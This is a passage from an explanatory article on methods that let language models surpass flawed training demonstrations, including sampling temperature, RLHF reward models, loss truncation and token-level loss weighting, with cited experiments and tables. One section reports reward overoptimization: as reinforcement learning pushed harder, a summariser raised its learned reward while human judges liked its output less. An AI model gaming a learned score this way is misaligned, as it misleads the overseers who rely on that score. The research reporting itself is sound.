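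To see where the gain came from, they analysed 100 games that the 1000-capped model played at the lowest temperature. For each position, they compared its move with others sampled at a temperature of 1. The lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, with much larger gains in a few positions. This fits the idea that the vote mainly prevents occasional blunders. The model's move matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. About a third of its moves were still outside Stockfish's top five, so the vote still left many weak moves.

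Some of the prevented blunders may have been the model's own. A small network that plays without being given the board position will sometimes assign probability to moves that no player would make, and a low temperature suppresses these too. But removing the model's own errors could only bring it up to the level of its demonstrators, so it doesn't explain how two models outperformed theirs.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play above that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data were not varied enough. They think a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. They measured how widely players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times, and found less variety in the datasets with higher rating caps. This is weak evidence, since it compares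 only three datasets, mostly covers openings and endgames, and doesn't measure whether players share mistakes. The two successful models both stopped at about 1500, so the third model's failure could also reflect a limit on how well such a small network can play.

Low temperatures also help language models on problems with one right answer. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 raised the base model's accuracy from 39.0% to 63.1%. A version further trained to follow instructions improved only from 73.1% to 75.4%, presumably because that training had already concentrated its probabilities on good answers. Nobody knows how well the writers of Qwen's training data would do on these problems, so the experiment doesn't show that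 the model beat its demonstrators.

### Other ways past the demonstrators

A vote fails when most people share a misconception, but a model may still learn the right answer if the people who hold it rarely write about the subject. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this skill selection, and they call the vote skill denoising. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. If each writes 95% of the text about their own field, a model that copies the data is right 87% of the time in both fields, even at a temperature of 1. Either person alone would average 60% across the two. The theorem that ruled out transcendence at this temperature doesn't apply, because it assumed that everyone was equally likely to answer every question.

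Abreu and colleagues tested both routes with simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world, so that the model couldn't have learned the facts in pretraining. In the denoising test, each expert had the right version of only 20% of the facts and a randomly chosen wrong version of the rest. GPT-2 fine-tuned on text from 100 such experts got over 80% of the facts right with greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts.

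In the selection test, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote more often about the areas they knew. Accuracy approached 100% when there were enough experts and they kept mostly to their own areas. Selection is supposed to help where non-experts share misconceptions. This experiment doesn't quite test that, because the experts' errors were still random replacements, which a vote could also have removed.

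The third route is skill generalization, in which a model combines facts from different experts to answer questions that none of them could. For example, one expert might know where a person was born and another might know the currency used there. A 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model was fine-tuned on single facts and on combinations of facts within each expert's area. It then correctly answered 34% of questions that combined facts across areas, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised this to over 60%. The test shows that a model can go beyond its demonstrators' knowledge, but because the experts wrote nothing false, it doesn't show that a model can do so when they make errors.

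### Where low temperature stops working

Sampling at low temperature favors the most likely token at each step, but this may not produce the most likely text overall. Suppose that 40% of the answers to a question begin with "The" and continue to the right answer, while 60% begin with "It" and split evenly among three wrong answers. The right answer is the most common, since each wrong answer appears only 20% of the time. But greedy decoding starts with "It", so it can only reach a wrong answer.

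*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses a similar example to argue for sharpening the probabilities of whole texts instead. In the example above, raising the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power makes the right one 84% likely, whereas a per-token temperature of 0.25 makes it only 16% likely. Nobody can compute this for every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly rewriting part of a draft and usually keeping the version with the higher probability under the model. On MATH500, their method raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 62.8% at a low temperature to 70.6%, but it generated about nine times as many tokens.

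Talwar and colleagues found that such methods work mainly by picking probable texts and do not really sample from the sharpened distribution. Generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest average log probability per token gave much of the same benefit. When they trained the base model to match the sharpened distribution more closely, its answers became uselessly short. Every added token lowers the probability of a text, so sharpening favors short answers even when they are incomplete.

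In open-ended writing, the most probable text is often bad even if the training text is good. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web pages. With greedy decoding, 73.7% of the continuations ended in a loop, repeating the same phrase at least three times, compared with 0.28% of the human-written originals. Each time a phrase recurred, GPT-2 gave it a higher probability, which made the loops hard to escape. People also tend to avoid stating the obvious, so good writing regularly contains words that are hard to predict.

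The most probable sequence can be very unusual. If a weighted coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but almost every real sequence has about 40 tails. Similarly, a text made only of the most likely words lacks the surprises that nearly all real texts contain.

Sampling at a temperature of 1 didn't work well for GPT-2 either. The text was often incoherent and harder to predict than human text, because tens of thousands of improbable tokens had enough combined probability to cause frequent mistakes. Holtzman and colleagues therefore proposed nucleus sampling, which samples only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 95%. With this method, loops occurred in 0.36% of texts, and the text was about as predictable as human writing. Nucleus sampling removes only rare errors, however. In the example with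 ten answers, the false answer has a probability of 10%, so a 95% cut-off leaves it in.

The results for newer models are mixed. Karan and Du used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to general requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo. A low temperature cut Qwen2.5-7B's win rate from 7.05% to 5.29% but raised the win rates of the two other models they tested.

A low temperature also reduces variety, because it suppresses uncommon answers whether they are wrong or just different. If 70% of readers would recommend one novel and 30% another, a model using greedy decoding will always name the first. Variety also matters for hard problems, since a rare approach may be the one that works. Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned an instruction-following model to sharpen its output by different amounts. Given many attempts at each problem, the model found at least one correct solution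 to fewer problems with strong sharpening than with mild sharpening.

### Choosing outputs by a learned score

If the right answer is uncommon but recognisable, it is better to generate several answers and pick a good one. When 60% of demonstrators share a mistake, greedy decoding always repeats it, but four samples at a temperature of 1 include at least one right answer 87% of the time. The hard part is building a system that can identify the right answer.

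Stiennon and colleagues built such a scorer for summaries in 2020. They found several problems with likelihood training, including low-quality demonstrations. Another is that the log loss doesn't distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. A third is that a model trains on human text but has to continue its own text when generating, which may lead to situations that didn't occur in training. They noted that better sampling often improves quality but can also cause repetition.

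They began with 123,169 Reddit posts whose authors had added their own short summaries, and fine-tuned models to imitate those summaries. They then showed hired labelers a post with two summaries and asked which was better, collecting about 65,000 such comparisons in all. From these they trained a reward model, which gives a summary y of a post x a score r(x, y). For each comparison, its training loss was

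− log σ( r(x, better summary) − r(x, worse summary) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference in scores into the probability that a labeler prefers the first summary. A difference of 1, for example, means a probability of 73%.

Finally, reinforcement learning trained the summariser to produce summaries with high values of

r(x, y) − β log [ p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ]

Here p is the model being trained and p₀ is the fine-tuned model it started from. The second term, weighted by β, penalises summaries that are much more probable under p than under p₀. This keeps the summariser close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned to give sensible scores.

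Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on preferences to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated the human summaries, the figure was 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on preferences did better than both. Its summaries tended to be longer, which labelers may reward, but labelers still preferred them about 65% of the time after a correction for length.

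All these models used greedy decoding, which had worked better than higher temperatures or nucleus sampling. The imitating model therefore had the full benefit of the vote but still fell short of its demonstrators, while a much smaller model trained on preferences surpassed them. A summary can be worded well in many ways, so a vote may have no clear winner. The imitating model's probabilities were also a poor guide to quality. When labelers compared two summaries from the preference-trained models, they chose the one to which the imitating model assigned the higher probability no more than half the time.

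Beating human demonstrations means little if the demonstrations are poor. Stiennon and colleagues avoided a popular dataset of news summaries partly because their labelers rated the first three sentences of each article above the human summary. They examined 20 cases in which the labelers strongly preferred the opening sentences. The human summary left out a key point in 13 of these cases and included information that wasn't in the article in 10. A model trained to imitate the dataset's summaries already surpassed them when sampled at a low temperature.

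The experiment doesn't show that comparisons are a better use of labelers' time than new demonstrations. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours, and Stiennon and colleagues could not spend as many more on writing better summaries for a model to imitate.

They also tried a simpler method, now called best-of-N, which samples N summaries from the imitating model and keeps the one with the highest score. It needs no further training of the summariser. Some methods take less compute and need no separate scorer. Developers can train a model with loss truncation, which skips the training examples with the highest log loss, and then keep only the samples to which the model assigns the highest probability. They can also train a model with quality labels and then ask it directly for good text.

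A learned score has errors, and selecting strongly for high scores also selects for those errors. As Stiennon and colleagues let reinforcement learning move the model further from the original, labelers liked its summaries more at first and then less, while the quality predicted by the reward model kept rising. The reward model also favoured longer summaries. When labelers had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

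Others had trained summarisers on human ratings before, but this experiment did much to make choosing outputs by a learned score the usual remedy for the faults of imitation. In 2022, OpenAI used the same method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train models to follow instructions in general. Developers have since added reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems whose answers can be checked automatically. Rewarding the answers that pass the check avoids the errors of a learned score.

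These checks seem to supply something that a model's own probabilities lack. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning beat Karan and Du's method of sharpening whole texts by about 5 to 14 points across four pairings of a model with a mathematics test. On one set of harder competition problems, sharpening scored 13.75%, against 13.33% for greedy decoding. In Karan and Du's own experiments, sharpening came within about four percentage points of this kind of reinforcement learning on MATH500, and did better on programming problems, for which the reinforcement learning had not trained the model.

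## Can training drop bad examples because the model finds them improbable?

Careful sampling changes a model's outputs but doesn't remove what the model learned from bad examples. Training could skip those examples instead, if developers had an easy way to find them. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) proposed using the model's own log loss. After some ordinary training, the examples to which the model still assigns very low probability are likely to be bad, so the rest of the training should ignore them.

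### Improbable headlines

Kang and Hashimoto worked mainly with Gigaword, a dataset that pairs the opening of a news article with its headline. They read 300 headlines and found that 35% stated facts that the opening did not contain. One article began with Microsoft unveiling a new operating system, and its headline added that businesses could get the upgrade on Thursday. A model can't work out the day from the opening, so if it learns to write such headlines, it has to make up the day.

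Headlines containing facts missing from the source text had an average log loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others. More than 80% of headlines with a loss above 40 contained such facts. These losses are totals over all the tokens in a headline, so part of the gap may reflect differences in length.

Some of these headlines are good journalism but bad training examples, because they don't match their prompts. One article, about the politician Donna Shalala wearing a mustache to promote public health, had a headline that was a pun about milk on her lip. The headline's author knew about the milk, but the model is given only the article's opening sentence, which doesn't mention it.

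### How bad examples pull a limited model off course

When a model is too limited to match the data, the log loss can push it toward a bad compromise. Kang and Hashimoto illustrate this by fitting a single Gaussian (a bell curve) to data with two clusters, one valid and one invalid.

Suppose that 90% of the data lie near 0 and the other 10%, which are invalid, lie near 20. A bell curve of fixed width has the lowest log loss when it is centered at the average of all the data, which is 2, where there are almost no data. Centering the curve on the valid cluster would be more useful, but with a width of 1, each invalid point would then add about 200 nats to the loss. In Kang and Hashimoto's version, the fitted curve peaks at about 3, between the clusters. Sampling at a low temperature can't fix this model, because even its most probable output hardly ever occurs in the data.

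### A measure with a ceiling

Total variation distance is a less sensitive way to compare a model q with the data p:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ | p(x) − q(x) |

The total variation distance between the data and the model ranges from 0, when the two distributions match, to 1, when they have no text in common. It also measures how well someone could tell them apart. Suppose a judge sees one text, drawn with equal chance from the data or the model, and guesses which it came from. If the best possible judge is wrong in a fraction e of cases, the distance is 1 − 2e.

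Total variation, like the KL divergence, is an average cost over the data:

TV(p, q) = Σ p(x) · max( 0, 1 − q(x)/p(x) )

A text that the model gives zero probability has a loss of 1 by this measure, but it makes the KL divergence infinite. Ignoring a tenth of the data therefore adds at most 0.1 to the total variation distance. In the earlier example with ten answers, the model that always gives a good answer has infinite log loss, but its total variation distance from the data is only 0.3.

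Total variation doesn't favor good examples either, since it is lowest when the model copies the data exactly, including the false answers. Its advantage is that a model that can't fit everything may leave out a small group of bad examples with only a limited penalty.

Training on total variation directly is difficult, because it depends on the true probability of each text, p(x), which nobody knows. The log loss needs no such knowledge. Pinsker's inequality, an established result, connects total variation to the KL divergence:

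TV(p, q)² ≤ ½ KL(p, q)

A small KL divergence thus guarantees a small total variation distance. But a KL divergence above 2 guarantees nothing, since total variation can't exceed 1 anyway. Kang and Hashimoto prove a version that still works when the model ignores part of the data. Remove a share c of the data and write p′ for the distribution of what remains. Then

TV(p, q)² ≤ ½ KL(p′, q) + 2c + c²

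In the proof, a is the total variation distance between the model and the remaining data. Removing a share c of the data changes its distribution by at most c, so the model's distance from the full data is at most a + c. Squaring this bound gives a² + 2ac + c². By Pinsker's inequality, a² is at most ½ KL(p′, q), and 2ac is at most 2c because a is at most 1.

For example, if c = 0.1 and a model matches 90% of the data perfectly but gives the other 10% zero probability, the true distance is 0.1. The KL divergence is infinite, so Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound, but the new bound is √0.21, or about 0.46. Most of the slack comes from the last step of the proof, since a + c is exactly 0.1 here.

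The theorem holds whichever texts are removed, so it gives no reason to think that improbable texts are bad. It is also uninformative when c exceeds about 0.41, because 2c + c² is then greater than 1. The main experiment used c = 0.6, so the theorem does not support its results.

### The training procedure

Kang and Hashimoto first trained a small network on all the headlines for 100,000 updates with the ordinary log loss, a stage they call hotstarting. At the start of training, a high loss is weak evidence that an example is bad, because the model assigns every example a low probability. Hotstarting also lets the model learn grammar and style from headlines whose facts are wrong.

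For the next 100,000 updates, the program used recent losses to estimate the threshold that a share c of the examples exceeded. It revised this estimate after every 10,000 examples. The program set any loss above the threshold to zero, so that example had no effect on the model. Skipped examples could return later if their loss fell below the threshold.

Later experiments support the decision to wait before dropping examples. In *MANTRA*, Zhao, Fard and Wu (2025) fine-tuned models to summarise code after replacing some of the summaries with random tokens. With 5% of the summaries replaced, one model, CodeT5+, had a lower average loss on the corrupted examples than on the clean ones in the first pass through the data (1.74 against 2.14). By the second pass, its loss on the corrupted examples was nearly twice its loss on the clean ones (0.57 against 0.30). Dropping high-loss examples in the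 first pass would have removed mostly good ones.

In the example with ten answers, truncation with c = 0.1 skips the false answer because it has the highest loss. Further training then moves the model toward 78% good and 22% careless answers. Unlike lowering the temperature, truncation changes the model itself, so the false answer stays rare at a temperature of 1.

### Results on headlines

Kang and Hashimoto compared the truncated model with an ordinary one using a measure called HUSE, which estimates 1 minus the total variation distance. Nine crowd workers rated how typical each headline seemed. A classifier then tried to tell human headlines from generated ones, using these ratings and the probability the model gave each headline. HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate, so a score of 1 means the classifier could do no better than chance. A second score, for quality, uses only the human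 ratings. A third measures diversity, or how well the model covers the range of headlines that people write.

| Method | Overall | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss truncation, temperature 1 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Ordinary training, temperature 1 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Ordinary training, nucleus sampling (90%) | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary training, beam search | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
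| Loss truncation with rejection sampling | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.12 |

The first two rows show the effect of training alone, since both models were sampled the same way. Truncation raised quality considerably but reduced diversity somewhat. The overall gain was small, with the classifier wrong 29% of the time instead of 27.5%. Nucleus sampling from the ordinary model raised quality by a similar amount but reduced diversity far more.

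Rejection sampling, in the last row, generates a batch of headlines, keeps the 10% with the lowest log loss, and picks one of these at random. Like beam search, it improves quality but loses almost all diversity.

In a separate test, crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information was in the article. Truncation with rejection sampling averaged 3.79, compared with 3.63 for the human headlines, 3.51 for beam search and 2.96 for ordinary sampling. The human headlines are a weak standard, because 35% of those in the earlier sample stated facts missing from the article. The test also didn't try rejection sampling on a model trained without truncation, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from truncation.

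### Is an improbable example a bad one?

By Kang and Hashimoto's definition, c = 0.6 means dropping 60% of the examples. If 35% of the headlines are faulty, training must have skipped valid headlines making up at least 25% of the data, or more than a third of all the valid ones. In practice, though, c may have been the share they kept. Their appendix reports scores at c = 0.9 that are no worse than at 0.6, which would be surprising if only a tenth of the data remained. If they dropped 40% instead, the valid headlines lost would make up at least 5% of the data.

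These minimums assume that every faulty headline has a higher loss than every valid one. But a good example can be improbable because it is one of many good options. If a question has fifty equally good answers, a model that matches the data gives each a probability of 2%, which is a loss of 3.9. If 10% of people answer another question with the same falsehood, that falsehood has a loss of only 2.3, so truncation would drop the good answers first.

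Truncation does even worse when many demonstrators make the same mistake. If 60% make it and 40% answer correctly, a model that matches those frequencies gives the mistake a loss of 0.51 and the correct answer a loss of 0.92, so dropping high-loss answers removes the correct ones. Low-temperature sampling fails in the same case, because both methods favor the most common answer.

This is a serious weakness because consistent faults can do more damage than scattered ones, as the untranslated copies did in Khayrallah and Koehn's experiments. A system quickly learns to copy, so the copies would soon have a low loss, while randomly mismatched sentences would remain hard to predict. Truncation would probably remove the fairly harmless mismatched pairs and keep the disastrous copies.

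A model can also learn to make a type of error even if each instance in the training data is improbable. *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a BBC article about a new cancer research center. The human summary mentioned £12.8 million of government funding, a figure that wasn't in the article. An ordinary model's six most probable summaries each included a different sum, from £1.2 million to £5 million. The exact figure in a training summary is hard to predict, but the words around it are easy to predict, so the example's total loss may not be unusually high.

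### Tests of factual accuracy

Flores and Cohan (2024) tested the link between high loss and false content in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, using five datasets of summaries and simplified texts. They counted a training text as faulty if it contained a name, number, date or medical condition absent from the source. Before fine-tuning, faulty and sound texts had about the same average loss, and in the medical dataset Cochrane the sound ones had the higher loss. After one pass through the data, faulty texts had higher average losses in all five datasets, but the two groups overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them cleanly.

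The table shows these average losses, followed by the share of generated texts that contained an unsupported detail.

| Dataset | Loss, sound texts | Loss, faulty texts | Errors, ordinary training | Errors, truncation | Errors, truncation by details only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 0.437 | 0.651 | 69.3% | 42.7% | 20.6% |
| MedEasi | 0.032 | 0.080 | 35.7% | 4.6% | 7.0% |
| ASSET | 0.034 | 0.055 | 17.0% | 14.2% | 6.9% |
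| CNN/DailyMail | 0.112 | 0.134 | 68.1% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| XSum | 0.043 | 0.049 | 76.9% | 72.6% | 75.5% |

Truncation reduced errors in all five datasets, but by very different amounts. The reduction was largest in MedEasi, where faulty texts had two and a half times the loss of sound ones, and smallest in XSum, where their loss was only 14% higher. Five datasets are too few to establish a rule, but this pattern is what we would expect if truncation works well only when faulty texts have clearly higher loss.

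Cochrane also has a common error in its summaries, many of which state that the evidence is current to a certain date although the source gives no date. The phrase is easy to learn, and fine-tuned models repeated it with incorrect dates.

Most tokens in a summary are ordinary words, so a false name or date has little effect on the summary's overall loss. Flores and Cohan therefore tried choosing which examples to drop by the loss on such details alone. This halved the error rate again on Cochrane and ASSET but did worse than ordinary truncation on the other three datasets. On Cochrane, it also cut the overlap with the human summaries to about half that of ordinary training. In XSum, the false details were easier to predict than the true ones. Later researchers have dropped individual tokens instead of whole examples.

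Cao and colleagues also found small gains from truncation on XSum, but it discarded much of the training data. They trained BART, a summarisation model, while dropping 30%, 50% or 70% of the examples. An automatic checker rated 34.6% of summaries as factual without truncation, and 36.4%, 37.5% and 38.8% with it. Overlap with the human summaries fell steadily as more examples were dropped, which may not be a fault, since the human summaries also contain invented details. But the truncated models also used fewer words that were not in the article, which suggests that they copied more.

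A model can become more accurate by copying more of its source, and Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, examined how much of the gain from truncation this could explain. On Gigaword, truncation raised the share of judgments that a headline was faithful to its article from 83.3% to 87.2%, but it also raised the share of words taken from the article from 76.1% to 79.6%. For comparison, they trained models on headlines grouped by how much they copied from the article, without checking any facts. Linear interpolation between the two of these models closest to the truncated model's level of copying gives a faithfulness of about 87.8%, slightly better than truncation.

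Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the improvement came mainly from copying, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. Along the same line, the extra copying accounts for less than one of the nearly four percentage points that truncation gained. Still, choosing training headlines that copy more worked at least as well as choosing those with a low loss, and it is easier.

### Heavy noise and larger models

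Truncation works only if enough of the training examples are clean. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Take It Literally*, trained a German-to-English translation model on 29,000 sentence pairs after shuffling, repeating or blanking out words in the English targets. Truncation sometimes helped slightly when corruption was low or moderate, but it performed badly when corruption was heavy. When most targets are damaged, removing the worst still leaves many bad ones and also discards useful phrases in the removed sentences.

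Liu and colleagues' own method keeps every example but gives the model credit for producing short word sequences from the target even if they appear in a different position. A repeated or misplaced word then does less damage. When the data was heavily corrupted, this method still produced usable translations, while ordinary training failed. It helps with faults in word order, but it wouldn't help with a fluent sentence that is false.

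Zhao and colleagues applied loss-based dropping to newer code models with about 7 billion parameters. After three passes through the data, their program fitted a mixture of bell curves to the losses and dropped the examples that appeared to belong to a separate high-loss group, so the share dropped wasn't fixed in advance. The table gives the quality of the code summaries (BLEU) on clean test data.

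| Model | Clean data, ordinary | Clean data, dropping | 15% corrupted, ordinary | 15% corrupted, dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 14.82 | 12.35 | 11.45 | 11.24 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 14.66 | 14.46 | 13.60 | 14.49 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 10.94 | 12.01 | 2.66 | 9.51 |

Dropping improbable examples prevented a near-total failure in Qwen and helped StarCoder2 a little, but it made CodeLlama slightly worse, although the abstract reports improvement for all models. CodeLlama did not benefit even though its losses separated clean from corrupted examples most clearly. It lost 2.5 points on clean data, presumably because the program discarded good examples that were hard for the model. On a second task, classifying the purpose of code changes, dropping helped all three models when 15% of the labels were wrong, but the test set had only 88 examples.

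Random tokens are about the easiest fault to detect by loss. Real mistakes are harder to detect because they usually resemble good text and depend on the input. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites earlier work in which BERT, an older language model, was robust to random wrong labels, but realistic ones greatly reduced its performance. A method's success on artificially corrupted data is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a real dataset.

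Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found larger gains from a related method, but in preference training rather than imitation. Each example in preference training contains a preferred and a rejected answer, and the model learns to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. They ranked the examples by difficulty by training models on half the data and measuring their loss on the other half, so that a model could not lower its loss on a bad example by memorising it. Dropping the hardest examples raised win rates against GPT-4 Turbo by 9% to 16%.

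Most of the dropped examples were probably not mistakes. When Gao and colleagues instead swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the hardest 40%, performance didn't recover. A sizeable minority could still have been errors, because swapping every pair also spoils the correct ones. Gao and colleagues think the examples were too difficult for the models. The best proportion of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. If that trend continues, the same rule would discard more of the useful examples when applied to larger models.

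### When a high loss is a reason to train harder

Some developers do the reverse of truncation and concentrate on high-loss examples, on the theory that a model has most to learn from what it can't yet predict. *DataFlex* (2026) describes a method by Sow and colleagues that gives these examples more weight in language model training, and reports that it sped up training and improved the final model. However, developers can't tell from loss alone whether an example is challenging or noisy. *ToReMi* (2025), which presents a method for choosing pretraining data, notes that researchers use high loss to find both kinds.

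The results on low-loss data are also confounded by other differences. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) compared whole fine-tuning datasets by perplexity, which is e raised to the average log loss per token. For many tasks and models, datasets with lower perplexity under the base model gave better results. *Data Whisperer* (2025), a method that selects examples for a particular task, also tended to choose low-perplexity text when it kept only 1% of the data. But text can be predictable because it is familiar in style, clearly written or simple, not only because it is free of errors. Easy examples may also work best in a tiny training set but be too limited for a large one.

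*Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) gives less weight to high-loss text during pretraining, but it applies the weights to whole subject areas. A subject with four times the average loss of another gets half as much weight per token. The method is meant to speed up learning from a mixture of subjects, so good results would not be evidence that it removes bad examples.

*Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) instead favours examples that lower the model's loss on a separate set of trusted text. A difficult but correct proof could score well by this measure and a common falsehood could score badly, whereas loss truncation would drop the proof and keep the falsehood. Testing every possible selection would require far too many training runs, so the method estimates each example's contribution. Someone must still supply the trusted text, which loss truncation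 was designed to do without.

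## Is it better to ignore improbable tokens than whole examples?

A page-long biography with one wrong date is still mostly worth imitating. Loss truncation has to keep or drop the whole page, but training can instead leave only the date out of the loss. The model still reads the date, so later words keep their context. Deleting the date would be worse, because the model would learn to imitate a broken sentence.

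A skipped error can still affect training. If a biography contains a wrong date and later gives the person's age based on it, the age is predictable from the context, so training probably won't skip it. But this only teaches the model what to write after such a date, without teaching it to write the date itself.

Finding the bad tokens is the harder problem. Most methods start from the same signal as loss truncation, the probability the model gives to the training text, but apply it to one token at a time.

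### How hard each token pulls

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, study a family of losses that includes the log loss:

loss of a token = (1 − pᵃ) / a

Here p is the model's probability for the token that came next, and a is a positive number that the developer chooses. As a approaches zero, the formula approaches −log p, the ordinary log loss. When a is 1, it becomes 1 − p, the plain-probability loss.

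The pull of a token is the size of the loss's slope with respect to the score that the network gives that token. Raising p slightly lowers the loss at a rate of pᵃ⁻¹, and raising the score increases p at a rate of p(1 − p). Multiplying these gives

pull = pᵃ(1 − p)

| Probability of the token | Log loss | Plain-probability loss | a = 10 | Log loss, skipping tokens below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
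| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | almost 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.16 | almost 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0005 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.035 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.009 | 0.01 |

The log loss is most sensitive to the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities, while the plain-probability loss is most sensitive to those with a probability of about 0.5. A token with a probability of 0.01 produces a gradient 100 times larger under the log loss than under the plain-probability loss.

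These losses also have different optimal models. The earlier prompt had seven good answers, two careless ones and one false one. If each kind of answer is a single token, a model that copies these proportions has an average plain-probability loss of 0.46. A model that always gives the good answer has a loss of 0.30, the lowest possible, but its log loss is infinite.

When a is between 0 and 1, the best model has the same output probabilities as a model that matches the data perfectly and is sampled at a temperature of 1 − a. With a = 0.5, for example, the false answer gets a probability of 1.9%. When a is 1 or more, the best model always gives the most common answer. These losses therefore train the model to favor the answers that are most common among demonstrators, including any mistake that most of them share.

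A model trained with the plain-probability loss may also take very long to reach the optimum. Suppose that every demonstration gives the same correct token, but the model starts with a probability of 0.01 for it. Both losses are lowest when that probability reaches 1, but the plain-probability loss starts with a gradient 100 times smaller, because it gives little weight to improbable tokens whether they are correct or not.

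### Earlier methods

*Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (Pang and He, 2020) derives nearly the same loss from reinforcement learning. Its method, GOLD, starts from a model trained with the log loss and then weights each token's log loss by the model's current probability for that token. The slope of log p is the slope of p divided by p, so multiplying it by p leaves the slope of p. The simplest version of GOLD is therefore the plain-probability loss, apart from an optional minimum weight for improbable tokens. A stronger version also gives a token more weight if the original model assigned high probability to it and the next few tokens.

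On a task of writing questions about a passage, the stronger version raised the overlap with human questions (BLEU) from 14.2 to 16.1. But the model's perplexity on human questions rose from 29 to 158, because it gave very low probability to many acceptable phrasings. GOLD's advantage was largest with random sampling. When Pang and He sampled from the 20 most probable tokens, the ordinary model scored 10.1 and GOLD scored 15.4. With greedy decoding, the scores were 14.1 and 16.1. Lowering the temperature can't change which token is most probable, so the two-point gain with greedy decoding must come from something other than sharper probabilities.

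Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, started from total variation, the measure that also motivated loss truncation. They proved that the total variation distance between whole texts is at most the expected sum of the distances at each token, so a model can train on one token at a time. The true probability of each token is still unknown. They replaced it with a mixture of the observed token and the model's own prediction, which led to a method called TaiLr. It multiplies each token's log loss by

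p / [ γ + (1 − γ) p ]

With γ = 0, every weight is 1, which gives the log loss. With γ = 1, the weight is p, as in the simplest version of GOLD. With γ = 0.1, a token with a probability of 0.5 has a weight of 0.91, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 0.09.

The best value of γ depends on how many good ways there are to continue a text. For German-to-English translation, a γ of about 0.1 worked best. TaiLr scored 35.05 BLEU, compared with 34.68 for GOLD, 34.48 for loss truncation and 34.27 for the log loss. For writing stories from a title, the best γ was about 0.00001. At that value, even a token with a probability of 0.001 keeps 99% of its weight.

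On stories, GOLD scored only 15.4 on MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text overall. The log loss scored 56.4 and TaiLr scored 64.6. Loss truncation scored 45.4. It dropped long stories because their total losses were high, so the model learned to write stories that were too short. Judging tokens individually avoids this bias against long texts.

### Looking at what the model expected instead

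A low probability can mean that the model strongly expected something else, or just that many continuations were possible. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Error Norm Truncation*, tell these cases apart by using the model's probabilities for all the tokens. Their score is the distance between the model's prediction and a prediction that gives the observed token a probability of 1:

error norm = √[ (1 − p)² + Σ q(other token)² ]

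where the sum runs over every token except the observed one. Suppose the observed token has a probability of 0.01. If the remaining probability is spread evenly over 99 other tokens, the error norm is 0.995. If it all sits on one other token, the error norm is 1.40, close to the maximum of 1.41. The log loss is 4.6 in both cases. A threshold of 1.2 would keep the first token and skip the second. An untrained model spreads its probabilities widely, so its error norms are all close to 1 and a fixed threshold skips almost nothing until the model has learned enough to make confident predictions.

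Li, Xu and colleagues tested this on English-to-French translation. They added faulty sentence pairs to a million good ones, either leaving the target in English or shuffling its words. The table shows translation quality (BLEU) and the number of added pairs as a share of the good ones.

| Method | No added faults | 10% untranslated | 50% untranslated | 50% shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 36.5 | 34.9 | 28.6 | 35.5 |
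| Loss truncation | 36.5 | 33.2 | 29.4 | 35.7 |
| TaiLr | 36.6 | 34.3 | 30.3 | 36.2 |
| Error norm truncation | 36.7 | 33.3 | 32.4 | 36.4 |

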